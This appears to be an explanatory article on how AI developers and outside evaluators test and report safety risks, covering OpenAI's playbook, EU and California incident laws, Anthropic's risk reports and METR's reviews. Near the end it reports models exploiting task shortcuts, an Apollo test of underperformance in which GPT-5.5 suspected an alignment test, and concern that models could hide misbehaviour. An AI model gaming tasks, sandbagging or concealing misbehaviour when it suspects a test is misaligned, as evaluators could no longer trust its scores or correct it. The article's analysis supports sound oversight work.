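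In a playbook published in May, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports and which model, tools and safeguards they tested. It also asks them to report how many attempts and how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked that the score was valid. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the kind of failure behind the summer's break-ins. Neither OpenAI nor the network asks for a worst-group score or the mean of the worst few per cent.

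Results can also depend on whether safeguards were on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, another FAR.AI publication, argues that companies should report results with and without them. A model may look safe only because it lacks a dangerous skill, and then the test provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable successor.

Incident-reporting laws require developers to report individual cases rather than rates. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

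A report of this kind keeps a failure from being lost in an average, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing the number of uses. These laws also define most reportable incidents by harm that has already happened, so they can leave out near misses. In AISI's test, the maintainer's refusal of the malicious code prevented the harm that would most clearly have made the case reportable. A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records.

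Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

### Arguing about catastrophe in words

Developers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, so they make written arguments about the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims about misalignment, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". It separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one pervasive and one that appears only in particular contexts.

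Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected with four other claims. The two based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment are that it is "unlikely", and the two about training are only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but much of this case relies on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour.

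A calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose the four arguments together reduce a probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but are worthless if the models can hide what they do. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they can, the probability is roughly 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.1 per cent, 11 times as high. A reader can't do this calculation if the report uses words like "unlikely" instead of numbers.

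The context-dependent kind is harder to rule out because it is rare. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from it is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The overall risk ratings are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and another of its reports used "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating is higher, but "low" could mean twice the earlier risk or 20 times.

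Putting a number on each claim would make disagreements easier to locate, though the numbers would still be judgements. A better argument for the verbal format is that outsiders can challenge it one step at a time, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done repeatedly. In March, METR (2026) criticised the strength of the reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

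METR was more favourable about the same topic in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Reporting only that the risk was "low" would have left out that disagreement.

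The misalignment section received a less thorough review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, so the reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence behind it was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

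### Objections to publishing tail figures

One severe failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so ranking models by such counts would often reflect luck. A developer can still publish the count, along with its confidence interval and a description of each severe case.

Many of these figures also depend on how much effort the tester makes. OpenAI's playbook cites a hacking test by AISI in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at that budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. Real attackers' resources also vary, so results for one, ten and 100 attempts would be more useful than a single score.

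It is harder to prevent developers from gaming the results. They can merge a weak group of items with a strong one, choose a convenient severity weight or end the search for failures early. Fixing the groups, weights and search budget in advance prevents the most obvious tricks, and keeping test items private makes it harder to train for the test. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding a large share of the items, but warns that rigid standards can also encourage gaming.

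The model can also distort results, so a score published without checking the model's runs and reasoning can look more certain than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and disallowed successes that exploited shortcuts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

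These checks are more credible when someone other than the developer does them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

Details of a severe failure can help attackers repeat it. Evaluators can often publish the number without the method, as FAR.AI did when it gave prices but held back some of its attacks. Attackers can still use a price to choose which model to try first, though FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model would probably try others anyway. The AAIMES Network suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies more detail, and developers the full findings so they can fix the problem.

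According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors, so it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its conclusions, but they will rest on evidence the public can't see. Because the public has to trust METR's judgement, it is important for evaluators to disclose who pays them and what a developer can remove from their reports.
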